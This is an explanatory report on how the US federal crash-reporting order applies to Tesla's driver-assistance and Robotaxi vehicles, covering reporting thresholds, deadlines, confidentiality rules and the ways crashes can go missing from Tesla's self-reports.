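# Tesla's crash disclosures for Full Self-Driving and Robotaxi, and whether self-reporting is complete

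## Tesla's systems and what complete reporting means

Tesla sells software that steers and brakes its customers' cars while the drivers watch the road. Since June 2025 it has also run Robotaxi, a ride-hailing service in cars meant to drive themselves. Both businesses fall under Standing General Order 2021-01, a crash-reporting rule that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, first issued in June 2021. The order requires a long list of carmakers, suppliers and robotaxi operators to report certain kinds of crash when one of their automated systems was running just before or during the crash. NHTSA publishes most of the contents of these reports every month.

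Tesla writes these reports, which are the main public record of crashes involving its software. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry because some had arrived months after the crashes. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and told the agency it had fixed the problem. It is still unclear what else might be missing and how anyone outside the company could tell.

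### Driver assistance and automated driving

How much a company must report depends on the kind of system. NHTSA classifies systems using a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers, a standards body. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. Level 2 driver assistance (Level 2 ADAS) handles both at once, but the human must supervise constantly and remains the driver. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system asks. A Level 4 system needs no such person as long as it stays within the conditions its makers set, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, groups Levels 3 to 5 together as automated driving systems (ADS).

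The General Order classifies a car as an ADS vehicle if its system is supposed to do all the driving, even if an employee is on board to catch its mistakes. Its definition applies "regardless of the presence of a safety operator" and includes any prototype that the company intends to become an ADS once mature. The classification therefore depends partly on the company's intentions, since a supervised prototype looks much like a Level 2 car to an onlooker. Tesla's software counts as driver assistance when a customer supervises it on the way to work, while similar software counts as an ADS when a Tesla employee supervises it in a Robotaxi.

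| Product | Who drives | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | The customer, with help from the system | Level 2 ADAS |
| FSD (Supervised) | The customer, with help from the system | Level 2 ADAS |
| Robotaxi with a safety monitor | The system; a Tesla employee aboard can intervene | ADS |
| Robotaxi without a monitor | The system; no Tesla employee aboard | ADS |
| Cybercab | The system; the car has no steering wheel or pedals | ADS |
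| Bay Area ride service | A human driver | Not an ADS service |

Autopilot is Tesla's older driver-assistance package. FSD (Supervised), short for "Full Self-Driving", is more ambitious, and its name has caused considerable confusion. Tesla states in a footnote to its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), a report to shareholders, that the product "does not make the vehicle autonomous". FSD is by far the larger business. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, an article on Tesla's third-quarter results.

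Tesla includes the San Francisco Bay Area, the last row of the table, in its Robotaxi coverage. The same shareholder update lists the status there as "Safety Driver", under a California passenger-carrier permit. Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric vehicles, calls the Bay Area operation an ordinary taxi service with human drivers. If one of those drivers crashes with FSD (Supervised) switched on, the crash belongs with the Level 2 reports.

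The classification matters because the General Order requires companies to report less severe crashes for ADS than for Level 2 systems. If a Robotaxi scrapes a parked car, Tesla may have to report it to NHTSA, but it does not have to report the same crash by a customer's car using FSD (Supervised). NHTSA acknowledges on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, where it publishes the data, that some companies misclassified Level 2 systems as ADS, and vice versa, under earlier versions of the rule.

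### The Robotaxi service, June 2025 to November 2026

The service is young, and it has changed character several times in eighteen months.

- 22 June 2025: Tesla opened the service in Austin, Texas, on a Sunday, as Fortune (2025) reported. It began as a pilot for invited riders in Model Y cars, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. The fleet was 10 to 12 cars, each with a safety monitor in a front seat.
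- 22 January 2026: Musk announced the first Austin rides with no monitor in the car. They involved only "a few" vehicles, in the words of Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, whom Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) quotes.
- April 2026: Tesla began rides without monitors in Dallas and Houston.
- July 2026: Miami, Orlando and Tampa followed, according to a passage from Tesla's second-quarter update that EVwire reprinted.
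- 3 September 2026: Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seat car built only for driverless use, into commercial service in Austin. That is the date in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified a car with no brake pedal or mirrors. Rides for the general public began the next afternoon, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab to launch public rides in Austin Sept 4*.

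Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*, reported that Tesla started taking Cybercab orders from selected customers in mid-November, at $29,990 plus $299 a month for the self-driving software. By the start of December the Cybercab was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas, and was due to start in Miami on 10 December. By then Robotaxi Tracker, a site that relies on public records and sightings by riders, had counted more than 1,300 vehicles in the whole Robotaxi fleet. These last figures come from Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

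The General Order applies to companies, not private owners, so when a customer's own Cybercab crashes, Tesla will still have to report it to NHTSA.

### Why NHTSA depends on the companies

A police officer at a crash can record the damage and the injuries, but will find it much harder to tell whether software was steering in the 30 seconds before it, which is what brings a crash under the General Order. The car may have a record of this, and if the car has a data link, the maker may have one too.

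NHTSA makes its case for renewing the General Order in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Under the older "early warning" system, the agency explains, companies sent reports only every quarter and included a death only if someone had already made a claim or alleged a defect. The reports did not identify which vehicles had driver assistance or an ADS. The agency argues that its ability to find defects in these systems would be limited without the General Order, and it counts the company reports as a primary source.

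Makers also tend to learn of crashes first. A car with good telemetry, which sends data to its maker wirelessly, can report an air-bag deployment almost at once. Makers of simpler systems may never learn of a crash unless the owner calls them. NHTSA therefore warns against using the totals to rank companies. A company whose cars send back a lot of data may file more reports than a rival simply because it knows about more of its crashes. Tesla's high counts partly reflect good data, which also make it harder for the company to claim that it didn't know about a crash it never reported.

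### Coverage, timeliness and content

"Complete" can mean three things here, and an invented crash helps to keep them apart.

On Tuesday 3 March 2026 a Robotaxi with no monitor turns right at a junction in Austin and knocks down a cyclist, who goes to hospital with a broken wrist. Within minutes the car sends Tesla a record of the impact. The General Order counts that record as notice, which it defines as any information, from any source and verified or not, that a crash may have happened. Tesla has five calendar days from notice to report a crash this serious, with no extra time for weekends, so the report is due on Sunday 8 March.

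Suppose first that the record goes into a database that nobody searches, and Tesla files nothing. This is a failure of coverage, meaning that a reportable crash has no report. NHTSA's public file for March then looks the same as if the crash had never happened. The gap comes to light only if someone else speaks up, such as the cyclist, a police officer, or a reporter who has the video.

Now suppose that Tesla finds the record in the summer and files on 20 August. Coverage is complete again, but the report is late. The delay matters because NHTSA wants early notice partly so that it can send investigators before evidence is lost. It also makes any count made in the meantime too low. A researcher who downloaded the agency's data in June would not have found the crash, and could not have known whether a missing report was late or would never come. Small delays are even harder to detect from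 outside, because the public file gives the dates in a report by month and year only. A reader could notice a gap from March to August, but not that a report due on 8 March came in on the 20th.

Finally, suppose that Tesla files on time, on 6 March, but the report gives little information. Whether its content is complete depends on whether Tesla has filled in every required field and whether the public can read them. Tesla would breach the General Order if it entered the cyclist's injury as unknown although a claim letter describes it. Or it might complete the form properly but mark the narrative, the free-text account of the crash, as confidential business information, which the order allows for three fields, including the narrative. NHTSA would then have the full account, but the public would learn only that a Model Y struck a cyclist in Austin in March, not whether the car cut across the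 cycle lane or the cyclist ran a red light.

NHTSA asked Tesla much the same questions in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter dated 10 October 2025. The agency asked about the cause and extent of the late reports, whether reports of earlier crashes were still outstanding, and whether the reports Tesla had filed contained all the required data. The letter is about what Tesla reports to NHTSA, but what NHTSA is allowed to publish matters just as much to the public.

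### Exposure

Even a complete and accurate set of crash reports would not show how much the cars had driven, which a reader needs to know to judge how often they crash. Statisticians call this exposure and usually measure it in miles. Ten crashes in 100,000 miles is a rate 100 times higher than ten crashes in 10 million miles. The General Order does not require companies to report their mileage or fleet size, and NHTSA does not adjust its published counts for either.

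Other sources fill the gap poorly. The first official count of Tesla's driverless fleet in Texas came from a new state registration rule, almost a year after the launch. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported that on 28 May 2026 the count was 42 Teslas, against 577 vehicles from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. An official register also doesn't show how many cars are in service. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) reported that Texas had 1,107 Cybercabs on its list by late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them. Riders will have missed some of the rest, and others were probably parked.

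Tesla publishes mileage, but its totals cover different kinds of driving. Its chart showed a total of about 2.4 million paid Robotaxi miles in June 2026. The service had covered 1 million miles without monitors by 4 September and nearly 2 million by the end of that month. On 2 December the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles but, as Kothari noted, did not make clear whether that included rides with monitors or testing before the launch. If it includes only driving without monitors, the fleet covered four times as far in nine weeks as in the previous eight months. That is possible, given how fast the fleet was growing, but the new total may instead include more kinds of driving.

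The choice of mileage figure strongly affects the crash rate. If Robotaxis without monitors had, for example, 20 reportable crashes, the rate would be one every 100,000 miles over 2 million miles, but one every 500,000 over 10 million. The service would look five times safer with the same crash reports.

A company can comply fully with the General Order and still leave the public unable to judge its cars. It can file on time, claim confidentiality for its narratives as the rule allows, and publish mileage on whatever terms it likes. A company can also break the rule without anyone noticing, because the information that triggers the reporting deadline is usually on its own servers, and the public file looks the same whether a crash went unreported or never happened.

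## What the federal order requires and what it leaves out

A crash may be missing from NHTSA's public file because Tesla failed to report it or because Tesla didn't have to. Readers need the wording of the General Order to tell which. The order consists of three numbered requests for reports, 21 definitions and 12 instructions, and it doesn't cover several ordinary kinds of crash.

### Who must report, and for which cars

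The order applies only to companies on a service list that NHTSA attaches to it. The agency served the first version on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and NHTSA counted 106 in the spring of 2026. The list includes carmakers such as Honda and BMW, truck makers, robotaxi operators, and suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia. Independent dealers and government bodies do not have to report.

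A carmaker must report on any vehicle with a Level 2 system or an ADS that it built, imported or operates. Tesla's duty to report therefore covers a customer's Model Y in Ohio as well as its own cars in Austin. When two companies share responsibility for a vehicle, one company's report is enough unless the other has materially different information. Tesla rarely shares responsibility because it builds the car, writes the software and runs the ride service.

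The crash must also have happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States, with the system engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. An attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement, even if it did not turn on. Suppose a customer using FSD (Supervised) on a highway takes over the steering when a truck drifts into her lane, then hits the barrier 20 seconds later. Tesla must consider that crash for reporting even though she was steering. If she had hit the barrier 40 seconds after taking over, the crash would fall outside the window.

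The 30-second window is generous, since a car at 60 mph covers half a mile in that time. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice of 26 May that answers public comments on the order, explains that drivers need time to take over and may be confused about whether they or the car are in control. With a window this wide, a report doesn't prove that the software was driving at the moment of impact, let alone that it caused the crash.

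### What counts as a crash, and as knowing about one

NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. A Tesla can be involved in a crash without touching anything. For example, if a Robotaxi brakes abruptly in a live lane and the driver behind swerves into a lamp post, the Robotaxi is involved as long as its braking contributed, or allegedly contributed, to the crash.

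The order, however, counts an event as a crash only if there is an impact. If a Robotaxi brakes so hard that a rider breaks a wrist on the seat in front, but no vehicle hits anything, Tesla does not have to report it, even if the rider goes to hospital. Tesla also does not have to report when a safety monitor stops the car a foot short of a pedestrian. Some people asked NHTSA in 2026 to add near misses and successful interventions, but the agency refused because of the extra reporting burden.

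The order defines notice as broadly as it defines a crash. Notice can come from news stories, customer complaints, insurance claims and lawsuits, as well as from the car's data. Notice also applies separately to each result that makes a crash reportable. If Tesla knows only that a customer's collision dented a bumper, and a lawyer's letter three weeks later alleges that the other driver went to hospital, Tesla has five days from receiving the letter to report the crash, whether or not it believes the claim.

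The weakness is that a company has notice only of information it has received. It must update a report when it learns something new, but NHTSA states on its website that the company does not have to seek more information. Tesla can therefore lawfully leave an injury field as "unknown" permanently if nobody tells it whether the people in the other car were hurt.

### Five days, a month or never

A company has five calendar days from notice to report a crash, under either kind of system, if it led to any of these:

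- a death;
- a trip to hospital for treatment, by anyone;
- a strike on a vulnerable road user, which means a pedestrian, a cyclist, a motorcyclist or anyone else who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels;
- an air bag deployment.

The harm can occur in any vehicle involved, so an air bag deployment in the other car is enough to trigger the five-day report. For an ADS, but not a Level 2 system, a tow-away of any vehicle involved also triggers it.

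An ADS company must also report many less serious crashes, by the 15th of the month after it gets notice. These include crashes in which the company can reasonably expect property damage to exceed $1,000. Below that figure, the company must still report the crash if the ADS car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object. Companies don't have to file these monthly reports for driver-assistance systems.

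The table applies these rules to five hypothetical crashes, each on a public road with the system engaged. The last column shows how the 2023 version of the order, which the current one replaced in June 2025, would have treated each crash.

| Crash | Robotaxi | FSD (Supervised) | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a guard rail and needs a tow; no injury, no air bag | Five days | No report | Five days, both systems |
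| Stands still while another car bumps it; $600 damage, no injury | No report | No report | ADS only |
| Scrapes a parked car; $600 damage, no injury | Monthly | No report | ADS only |
| Knocks down a cyclist, who is bruised but refuses an ambulance | Five days | Five days | One day, both systems |
| Hits a car whose air bag deploys; nobody hurt | Five days | Five days | Five days, both systems |

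The guard-rail crash shows how much the 2025 amendment removed from the Level 2 record. A collision that disables a car can easily leave the air bags undeployed and the driver unhurt, and Tesla no longer has to report such a crash to NHTSA if a customer was using FSD (Supervised). The change also makes Tesla's Level 2 counts from before and after 16 June 2025 hard to compare, because part of any fall would result from the new rule, not from changes in the software.

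NHTSA meant the exemption for stationary cars to filter out minor bumps that are usually the other driver's fault. It concedes that an automated car can contribute to a crash while standing still. A Robotaxi could do so by stopping for no reason in a traffic lane. The agency says it will still hear of serious cases, because a crash must be reported within five days if it causes an injury that needs hospital treatment or sets off an air bag. But no report is due if the rider in the bumped Robotaxi goes home with a sore neck and sees a doctor a few days later.

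Each company makes its own estimate of whether a crash's damage reaches the $1,000 threshold. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade body, argued in its comment that even a small bump can easily cost more than $1,000 to repair on a modern car, especially one with ADS sensors. If so, the threshold excludes few crashes. But outsiders can't check borderline estimates, because a crash estimated at $950 rather than $1,050 never reaches the public file.

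Monthly reports make up 2,615 of the roughly 5,425 ADS crash reports that NHTSA expects from the whole industry each year. It expects 3,704 reports for Level 2 systems, although those are on millions of cars and ADS vehicles number in the thousands. The agency justifies the stricter treatment of ADS on the grounds that an ADS does all of the driving, with no driver to catch its errors. A handful of Tesla's Robotaxis can therefore generate a fuller public record of small collisions than its whole fleet of customers' cars.

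### Updates and penalties

After a five-day report, a company must file an update if it learns anything materially new about one of nine fields, including whether the system was engaged, the worst alleged injury, the damage, the air bags and the narrative. The update must be a complete report and is due by the 15th of the following month. Monthly ADS reports don't require updates, so if a $1,500 repair estimate in one later rises to $9,000, Tesla doesn't have to correct it.

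A company that lacks some of the information at the five-day deadline must file what it has and explain what is missing. Uncertainty about the facts therefore does not excuse a late report. In the order, NHTSA explicitly prefers an incomplete report on time to a complete one weeks later.

NHTSA can seek civil penalties from a company that fails to respond "timely, fully, or truthfully". The maximum is $27,874 per violation per day, up to $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. At that rate, a report filed 100 days late could cost almost $2.8 million, and 50 such reports would reach the cap. The agency may ask for much less. It can also refer a company to the Justice Department, which can sue to force a response.

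NHTSA reserved the right to act on late, partial or untruthful reports under the 2021 and 2023 versions of the order, so Tesla remains liable for failures that predate June 2025, even though those versions have been replaced.

### What changed between 2021 and 2025

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), dated 29 June 2021, gave companies 24 hours to report serious crashes. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced it that August without changing the substance. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), in force from 15 May 2023, governed most of Tesla's driver-assistance record before the summer of 2025. It required companies to report crashes involving a death, hospital treatment or a vulnerable road user within one day, with an update within ten. Companies also had to report every ADS crash, however slight.

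The 2025 amendment mostly changed deadlines and thresholds, and the definitions of crash and notice have barely changed since 2021. NHTSA said the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often came several days later. It added that most companies contacted it directly as soon as they learned of an especially notable crash, without waiting for the form.

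The order also no longer requires the monthly "nothing to report" filing. Under the 2023 version, a company with no new crashes or updates had to confirm that to the agency every month, and a false confirmation would have been a breach in itself. The change matters little for Tesla, which has so many cars on the road that it would seldom have a month with nothing to report. But when a small robotaxi operator files nothing, the agency no longer gets confirmation that there was nothing to report.

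*NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, recalls talk early in the second Trump administration that NHTSA would scrap the order. Instead, the agency kept the order's structure and eased its requirements. The new version took effect six days before Tesla opened its Robotaxi service, so the service has never operated under the older, stricter version.

### What a company may keep from the public

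NHTSA says almost nothing on the crash form can be a trade secret, because police and public crash databases already hold the same kind of information. Its only exceptions are the narrative, the version of the automation software, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions its makers designed the system for).

To keep the software version or the design domain confidential, the company ticks a box and the portal hides the whole answer. In the narrative, the company must type brackets around the specific words it wants to protect. If it ticks the box but adds no brackets, its claim is invalid. For every claim, it must also email NHTSA's chief counsel a letter of justification, a certificate, and full and redacted copies of the report.

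NHTSA warns twice in the order that confidentiality claims should be "narrowly tailored" to information that the law protects. The bracket system is clearly meant to leave a readable account with a few words missing. But a company can bracket the entire text, as Tesla has often done, and the agency must then withhold it until the chief counsel rules on the claim. The order sets no deadline for that ruling, which makes the warning weak, because a company that claims too much loses nothing while it waits.

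### The 2026 renewal and the critics

A federal agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to collect information from the public on this scale. OMB had last approved the collection of crash reports on 6 March 2023, for three years. The renewal began on 4 March 2026 with NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). NHTSA received 14 comments, four of them from one man. Most supported the extension but asked for changes. NHTSA considered the comments and left the order unchanged.

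Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organisation, objected to keeping the narratives secret. It accepted that some technical details deserve protection but argued that the facts of a crash on a public road should carry "a heavy presumption of transparency". NHTSA lists the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the transport departments of Virginia and Texas among others who raised the handling of the public data. The agency replied that federal law forbids it to release confidential material to third parties, including state governments, and that it would keep reviewing whether it could publish more. That is a fair account of the law on valid confidentiality claims, but most of the critics' complaint concerns claims that may not be valid, and the agency offered no timetable for those.

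Consumer Reports also criticized the definition of notice. A maker only has to report crashes it learns about, so it can avoid the duty by not collecting crash data, even if it gathers other data from the same cars. Consumer Reports cited two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Ford had telematics programs for evaluating BlueCruise but had "never intended" them for complying with the General Order. Ford learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Consumer Reports proposed requiring any maker with the technical means to monitor its cars to find and report their crashes.

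NHTSA answered that notice is not limited to telematics. A company therefore can't ignore a newspaper story about a crash just because its own servers have no record of it. But this doesn't address the objection that a company can arrange its data so that crash records never arrive. That gap helps manufacturers that collect little data, whereas Tesla collects a lot. Under the present wording, Tesla has notice when it receives a crash record, so Consumer Reports' amendment would add little to its duties.

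### Mileage and verification

Some commenters wanted NHTSA to collect mileage as well, but it declined. It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and said it had not designed the program to compare different technologies like for like. Fleet mileage would change the focus of the reports and add to the work, and the agency can demand it from a particular company during an investigation.

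The Alliance for Automotive Innovation used the same gap to argue against the order, saying that crash counts without vehicle numbers or miles have limited use for meaningful analysis. But its recommended changes did not include mileage. If the lack of exposure data were its main worry, the simplest remedy would be to supply the data, and its members already know roughly how many cars they have sold. NHTSA's position is more coherent, since an agency looking for defects can act on a single alarming crash without knowing the crash rate.

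Other commenters asked for independent checks on what companies file. One of them, Robo Shepherd chief executive Kent Marsh (2026), also called for standard definitions, categories and metrics in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*. NHTSA replied that real-time verification by third parties, or tamper-proof audit logs, would amount to design standards for cars, which a reporting rule cannot impose. It also said verification would delay the reports.

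The argument about delay holds for checks made before a report is filed, but not for audits made afterwards. NHTSA could, for example, draw 50 air-bag records at random from a company's servers each year and check whether each one has a matching report. This would add work for both the agency and the company. NHTSA did not discuss such an audit. It said that it compares the reports with police records, media stories and consumer complaints to make sure that companies are filing what they should. Those sources work well for finding crashes that made the news, but much less well for finding a crash in which an air bag went off on an empty road and the police report never mentions software.

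### The burden argument

The carmakers' alliance objected to continuing the order in its present form. Its recommendations would shrink the record considerably:

- an end to all Level 2 reporting;
- no reports of ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage;
- a window of 5 seconds before the crash instead of 30, in line with a UN regulation that it cites as the European practice (Tesla uses five seconds in its own safety statistics);
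- five business days to report instead of five calendar days.

NHTSA estimates that complying with the order takes the whole industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version, at a labour cost of about $2.4 million. The estimate allows two hours for every report and update that companies file. But as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out, makers must also examine crashes that turn out not to be reportable. Between 2018 and 2022, makers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under the older early-warning rules. Not all of those involved cars with driver assistance, but examining them at one hour each would take nearly as long as all the work in the agency's estimate.

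The cost still looks modest. NHTSA's estimate works out to about $22,000 a year for each of the roughly 110 companies it expects to report, and five times that would be about $110,000. A carmaker with many Level 2 cars will pay more than average, but it also has more crashes that regulators might want to know about.

The alliance's argument about procedure was stronger. It said NHTSA should use formal rulemaking with public comment, rather than an order, to impose duties covering most new cars. By the alliance's figures, more than a quarter of new cars for the 2021 model year had Level 2 features, and by 2025 one common form of hands-on steering assistance was available in about half.

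NHTSA rejected all four requests. It said that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations and that a shorter window would make it harder to compare new reports with old ones. The Level 2 request mattered by far the most for Tesla, because granting it would have removed crashes under Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) from the General Order and left only Robotaxi crashes in the public file.

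### Where the renewal and the regulation stand

In March 2026 NHTSA asked to extend a "currently approved" information collection. By 26 May it was asking OMB to reinstate a "previously approved" one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. According to the notice, under the Paperwork Reduction Act nobody has to respond to a federal information collection without a valid OMB control number. A company might try to use that rule to excuse a report it missed during the gap. NHTSA did not address this possibility, and the order also rests on the agency's separate power under vehicle safety law to demand reports.

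Comments on the May request closed in late June. It is unclear whether OMB has approved it since.

NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation (RIN 2127-AM63), but progress has been slow. In *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, an alert from the period of the 2023 version, the law firm Honigman told clients to expect a proposal that November. The transport department again promised one in its spring 2025 agenda, and Sidley said it would largely codify the order and might widen its scope. In May 2026 NHTSA was still "planning a rulemaking" and wrote of the proposal as uncertain. In a later post, Sidley reported that the crash-reporting rule was still on the agenda after the agency had withdrawn a separate proposal for overseeing automated vehicles.

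The General Order expires on 24 April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the current version, unless the agency renews it or finishes the rule first. A regulation would last until NHTSA formally changed it.

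## How Tesla learns of a crash and where one can drop out

Tesla often first learns of a crash from the car itself, which sends a record over the mobile network to Tesla's servers after a hard impact. Software then has to find the record and work out which system was driving, and an employee has to turn it into a report. A crash can go unreported if any of these steps fails.

Tesla described the process to NHTSA in November 2025 as part of the agency's audit. But in Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a company lawyer asked the agency to keep the description secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use it to improve their own systems. Outsiders have to piece the process together from NHTSA's investigations and what Tesla has written for other purposes.

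| Step | What can go wrong | What the public file would show |
|---|---|---|
| The car registers the impact | The jolt is too weak to trigger a record | Nothing, unless someone tells Tesla |
| The car sends the record | No signal, a faulty module or a smashed antenna | Nothing, or a late report |
| Tesla stores and searches its records | An outage or a bad search hides the record | Nothing at first, then perhaps a batch of old crashes |
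| Tesla labels the system in use | The label wrongly shows manual driving, or no system at all | Nothing, or an entry in the wrong file |
| An employee reviews the crash | A backlog, or facts that the car can't record | A late report, or fields marked "unknown" |
| Tesla files the report | An error in the form, such as a wrong vehicle number | One crash that may look like two |

### What makes a car send a record

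NHTSA examined which crashes Tesla receives data on during EA22002, an Autopilot investigation it closed in April 2024. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla "largely receives data for crashes only with pyrotechnic deployment". Pyrotechnic devices are set off by a small explosive charge and include air bags, the pre-tensioners that tighten seat belts, and on some cars a hood that protects pedestrians. NHTSA found in national crash data that only 18 percent of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved an air bag deployment.

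That 18 percent figure covers every make of car, so the share of Autopilot crashes that Tesla detects might differ. It might be higher, because pre-tensioners can fire when air bags don't, or lower, because some messages never arrive. Air bags deploy in an even smaller share of all crashes, since many crashes are never reported to police. Tesla's FSD safety page cites an NHTSA estimate that 60 percent of crashes with only property damage and 32 percent of crashes with injuries go unreported.

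Much of this gap is consistent with the General Order, which does not require Tesla to report minor crashes under driver assistance. For example, Electrek reported that NHTSA identified 97 crashes in its inquiry into Summon, a feature that moves a parked car to its owner at low speed, and closed the case in April 2026. None of the reported crashes involved an injury, an air bag deployment, a tow or a strike on a pedestrian or cyclist, so the order did not require Tesla to report any of them.

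Tesla must report a pedestrian strike within five days even if the car is barely scratched, but the impact may be too small for the car to detect. A two-tonne car that hits a 75-kilogram person at 30 mph slows by only about 1 mph, and air bags respond to large, sudden changes in speed. The protective hood may deploy on cars that have one, but a glancing blow to a cyclist could trigger neither the hood nor the air bags.

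Tesla comes close to conceding this on its safety page, where it says the federal database of fatal crashes includes some "non-deployment or difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types". Tesla doesn't name the object types, but the most likely ones are pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. EA22002 included one severe crash of this kind, in which a Model Y at highway speed hit a child leaving a school bus in North Carolina in March 2023. NHTSA did not say how Tesla learned of it.

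Tesla does receive some records of weaker impacts. *Article 39*, a dashboard Tesla prepared for European regulators, counts low-severity collisions using "near-deploy" events from the restraint control module, the computer that controls air bag deployment. Tesla does not log these events on cars without active safety features, but this hardly affects reporting under the General Order because those cars are mainly early Model S and Model X cars that predate Autopilot.

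Near-deploy records only partly fill the gap. They are evidence that the car was jolted, but they don't show what it hit or whether anyone went to hospital. Tesla would have to watch the video or hear from someone involved to learn that, and the General Order does not require it to investigate. So Tesla can hold a record of a reportable crash that doesn't show the crash is reportable.

### When the message does not get through

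NHTSA found that Tesla receives crash data only if the car has a suitable cellular connection and the crash has not damaged its antenna. The agency concluded that Tesla is not aware of every Autopilot crash, "even for severe crashes". The agency's review found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's telemetry had missed, but it did not publish how many.

Tesla acknowledges on its safety page that cellular connectivity and damage to communication systems, among other things, may affect its ability to capture certain events. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed this out in a letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), and asked whether the agency had evaluated how many crashes might be missing as a result.

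A car that crashes outside cell coverage may be able to send its record later, if it still works and someone drives or tows it back into range, but one that burns or goes under a truck may never send anything. Harder impacts are more likely to destroy the transmitter, so the crashes missing from Tesla's automatic records will include a disproportionate number of the worst ones.

Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, wrote that he knew of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it had received no data because of catastrophic damage. He did not list them, and the senators relied on his article when they made the same point, so their statement is not independent evidence. In an earlier case, Gao Yaning died in a Tesla near Handan, China, in January 2016, and Tesla said that damage had prevented it from retrieving the car's data remotely, according to a Wikipedia article included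 in testimony to the Oregon Legislature.

If a transmission fails, the data may still be in the car. Most modern cars have an event data recorder, which stores the last few seconds before an impact, and a Tesla also keeps logs and video on board. NHTSA used all of these when it analysed 446 crashes in detail for EA22002, and lawyers have recovered crash data from damaged cars during lawsuits. To recover data this way, someone has to know about the crash and get hold of the car.

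Faulty parts can also break a car's connection to Tesla. In its letters to Tesla about the late reports, NHTSA asked about modules that "were not performing as designed" for reasons other than crash damage. A faulty module could prevent a car from sending data after a moderate crash as easily as after a severe one, so the resulting gaps would be harder to predict than those caused by crash damage.

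### On Tesla's servers

Once a record of a crash reaches Tesla, the company has notice, and failing to report the crash probably violates the General Order even if no search ever finds the record. The definition of notice doesn't require an employee to have read the record, though Tesla could argue that nobody there knew about the crash.

NHTSA's auditors asked about this kind of failure when they requested a history of outages in Tesla's database query engines. A failed search would not be visible in the public file at first. If Tesla later repaired it and worked through the backlog, the file would contain a group of reports with the same submission month and much older crash dates.

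Long delays occur even for fatal crashes. Tesla did not submit its General Order report on a fatal FSD crash of 28 November 2023 until 27 June 2024, seven months later, although the old one-day rule applied. The crash was one of those that led NHTSA to investigate how FSD copes with glare, dust and fog. The public file doesn't include the date Tesla first had notice, which outsiders would need to tell whether the message failed to arrive, a search missed it or an employee was slow.

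### Which system was engaged

Tesla also has to separate crashes under FSD or Autopilot from crashes without either. Most of its crash records probably come from manual driving. Its European dashboard shows about 25 billion miles of manual driving in North America in 2025, against 1.9 billion with FSD on cars with its Hardware 4 computer. If Tesla mislabels an FSD crash as manual, the crash is lost among a much larger number that Tesla has no duty to report.

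The best evidence of trouble at this step comes from Tesla. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the NHTSA document that moved the glare and fog investigation from its first phase to a more serious stage, reports that Tesla told the agency about "internal data and labeling limitations" that prevented it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes these limitations "could have led to under-reporting" for parts of the period it was studying.

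The admission covers only the crashes relevant to one NHTSA investigation, and NHTSA gave no estimate of how many might be missing. Tesla might also have filed some of them under the General Order without identifying them as FSD crashes, in which case they would be in the public file under another description. Still, the statement shows that Tesla could not always tell from its records whether a crash involved FSD.

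Tesla's safety statistics count crashes that happen within five seconds of the driver-assistance system being in use, while its General Order reports use a 30-second window. If Tesla applied the shorter window to those reports too, it would leave out some crashes. Nothing public shows that it does, but NHTSA's figures suggest that the effect would matter. The agency found 55 crashes in which drivers seemed to have switched off Autopilot's steering by accident, usually by nudging the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them the crash came less than five seconds later, so a five-second window could miss up to 12, or about one in five.

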